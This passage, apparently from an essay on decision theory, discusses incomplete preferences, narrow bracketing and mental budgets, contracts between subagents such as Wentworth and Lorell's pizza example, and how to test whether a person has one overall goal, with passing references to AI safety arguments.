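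Part of the disagreement concerns gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left-hand box. However the coin lands, the woman has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But the left-hand box gives her the same chances of egg and album as the other, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer it. Their argument supports the lottery in Wentworth and Lorell's contract, which improves the pair's chances even though David will sometimes eat pepperoni when he would otherwise have had anchovy. However, an agent that plans ahead could adopt the same lottery as part of its plan, without changing its preferences.

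### Missing and conflicting preferences

Thornley and Petersen defend agents that lack a preference between some options. A narrow bracketer, by contrast, puts two definite values on the same thing. People's buying and selling prices for a concert ticket illustrate the difference.

| How she values the ticket | Most she will pay | Least she will accept | What an outsider can make |
|---|---|---|---|
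| One definite value | £12 | £12 | Nothing |
| A missing preference | £8 | £15 | Nothing |
| Conflicting values in separate choices | £15 | £8 | Up to £7 |

*Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) explains that preferences can be incomplete because a person thinks several utility functions are reasonable and they disagree. Suppose one function values the ticket at £8 and another at £15, and she trades only when the trade is an improvement under both. She then buys only at £8 or less and sells only at £15 or more, so she can't lose money by buying the ticket and reselling it. In the last row, the prices are reversed, so an outsider can sell her the ticket for £15 and buy it back for £8. Thornley's policy would prevent this only if she considered the two offers together, which a narrow bracketer doesn't do.

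Hard budgets look more like a missing preference, since the owner won't move money between them in either direction. Costly limits are an intermediate case, because the man who pays £14 for £10 still gains by his own standards.

It is hard to tell from purchases which kind of preference a person has. The woman whose purchases of food and fun violated GARP bought more fun in May and more food in June. If she ranks one basket above another only when it has at least as much of both goods and more of one, she has no preference between these two baskets and may choose any basket that uses up her money in either month. Her purchases are consistent with both this explanation and two budgets that changed between May and June. Offering to exchange baskets would help distinguish the two explanations. If she lacks a preference, she can refuse to swap in either month, but if her values conflict, she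 may pay to swap in May and pay again to swap back in June.

Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that testing for incomplete preferences is computationally hard when the researcher can't choose which options people face. Blow and Crawford's separable accounts are easier to test if the researcher knows the grouping.

### Deals that the parts can break

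Wentworth and Lorell assume that John and David keep to their contract. Suppose David can break it. If he loses the lottery, he is supposed to accept pepperoni, worth 2 units to him, when he could keep anchovy, worth 3. If he always refuses, the pair have mushroom on 40% of days and anchovy on the other 60%. David then averages 2.2 units and John 1.4, less than the 1.5 John had with no contract. John will foresee this and refuse to sign.

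A penalty of at least 1 unit for each broken promise would make David keep his word. A penalty of half a unit would have no effect, because the pizza in this example can't be half anchovy and half pepperoni. Money is easier to divide, so the woman who felt 0.2 units of guilt for each pound she moved still moved £9 of the £16 that a single budget would have required. Partial enforcement therefore brings accounts closer together without merging them. It allows small adjustments but blocks larger ones, as well as exchanges in which one side has to give up something now and trust the other to repay it later.

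People may also leave a deal incomplete on purpose. Hart and Halonen-Akatwijuka (2024) argue in *More is Less* that parties sometimes leave events they can easily foresee and describe out of a contract, because adding a clause for each event has drawbacks as well as benefits. Someone who allows herself to exceed her food budget for birthdays settles one question but may raise others, such as whether anniversaries and promotions should count too.

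The planner has a stronger reason to refuse. In a month with Becky, Ann's separate caps raise her savings from £120 to about £131. The doer would welcome a merger of the clothes and restaurant budgets, but the planner would veto it because the separation protects her long-run aim. When Ann refuses a free transfer, she gives up its benefit to secure savings she could not otherwise count on, though an outsider might conclude that she was wasting money.

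This does not refute Wentworth and Lorell, because a better contract may exist. Suppose Ann could divide her £420 only in the three ways the planner wants, one for a month with Becky, one for a month with Cindy and one for a month with both. With the preferences in Galperti's example, the doer would always pick the one meant for that month, so Ann would behave as if she had only the planner's goal. Separate caps do worse than this menu because they can't make her savings depend on the mix of things she buys.

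Galperti considers only caps and a savings floor, and acknowledges that more general rules are much harder to analyse. They are also harder to follow. Ann needs just three baskets because her tastes take just three forms, but someone whose tastes vary continuously would need a long list of baskets and would have to remember and obey it while shopping. The planner may therefore keep the accounts separate even though she and the doer could both imagine a better arrangement.

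The more an agent loses by keeping budgets separate, the more pressure there is to merge them. If the man with separate budgets for clothes and books deals with a trader who has no competitors, his losses give him a reason to reorganise his accounts. Competition among traders would reduce those losses and weaken that reason.

### Prediction as a test

An observer can nearly always invent a goal that fits what an agent has done. AI Impacts, an AI research organisation, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. The traveller may simply have wanted a holiday, though an airline could claim to have pumped them for money. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can cover an agent's whole history of states and actions, not just the resources it ends up with, and argues that preferences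 over actions could make AI systems safer.

To judge whether someone with separate budgets has one goal, we can test whether a single overall goal predicts her next choices better than a goal for each account, using the same information. This is more useful than finding one utility function that fits the choices she has already made. If she hates to spend food money on films, we can make the function fit by counting obedience to the budget as a good like any other, but a function that gains a new good whenever her behaviour changes predicts nothing.

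The last condition matters because account models can easily get an unfair advantage. If a researcher gives the account model the £80 that a woman spent on food this month, the model only has to predict which food she bought. A model with one goal has to predict the £80 as well. A fair test would use her past purchases, her total spending and the new prices as inputs to both models, and the account model would need its own rule for setting the budgets. Researchers would also have to penalise models for flexibility, as Ellis and Freeman did when they compared kinds of bracketing.

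Which model best describes a person may depend on the period it covers. The evidence on petrol and on paired choices suggests that the account model would often predict choices better over short periods. A model with a single budget predicted far too little switching to regular petrol, and narrow bracketing best described most of Ellis and Freeman's participants. Over several years, a model with an overall goal might do better, because people have time to revise budgets that no longer suit them.

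Changing the limits would be a stronger test than extending the record. If a woman's budgets are only a way to save mental effort, she should spend more on films when someone points out that it is an unusually good month for them. If they are a planner's defence against a doer, she may welcome the advice on the day but later wish nobody had given it. Wentworth imagines a different test, in which a future AI examines a complete map of a human brain to find out whether it contains one optimiser or several that negotiate. Wentworth bets that several is closer to the truth.

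### Whether broad bracketing is always the rational standard

A person who brackets broadly, considering all her choices together, can still make the same choices as a narrow bracketer, so if thinking takes no effort, she can't do worse by her own standards. This is hard to dispute when the outcomes are sums of money, as in Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions.

But the argument depends on her having a single set of standards. If the doer is in charge, considering everything together only helps the doer get what it wants. If she expects this, she may sensibly prefer narrower accounts, although the planner has to think broadly to choose them well.

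A different objection is based on incomplete preferences. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues that invariance presupposes complete preferences, and that an agent without them can rationally let the description of the options affect its choice. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, also uses incomplete preferences to give a rational analysis of several well-known anomalies in behaviour.

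The calculator problem shows the limits of this defence. If a shopper has no definite view on whether saving $5 is worth a 20-minute drive, she does nothing wrong by driving when the saving is a third of the price and staying put when it is 4%. But suppose she knows she will face two such decisions in one week. She drives 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, then refuses a 20-minute drive to save $10 on a $200 coat. If she had done the reverse, she would have spent the same time driving and saved $5 more.

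Each decision is permissible by itself, but the pair is dominated, because another available pair would leave her better off whatever her time is worth. To avoid such pairs, she has to remember what she turned down or plan the two trips together. Missing preferences therefore give her some freedom in each decision, but she still has to take the other decision into account.
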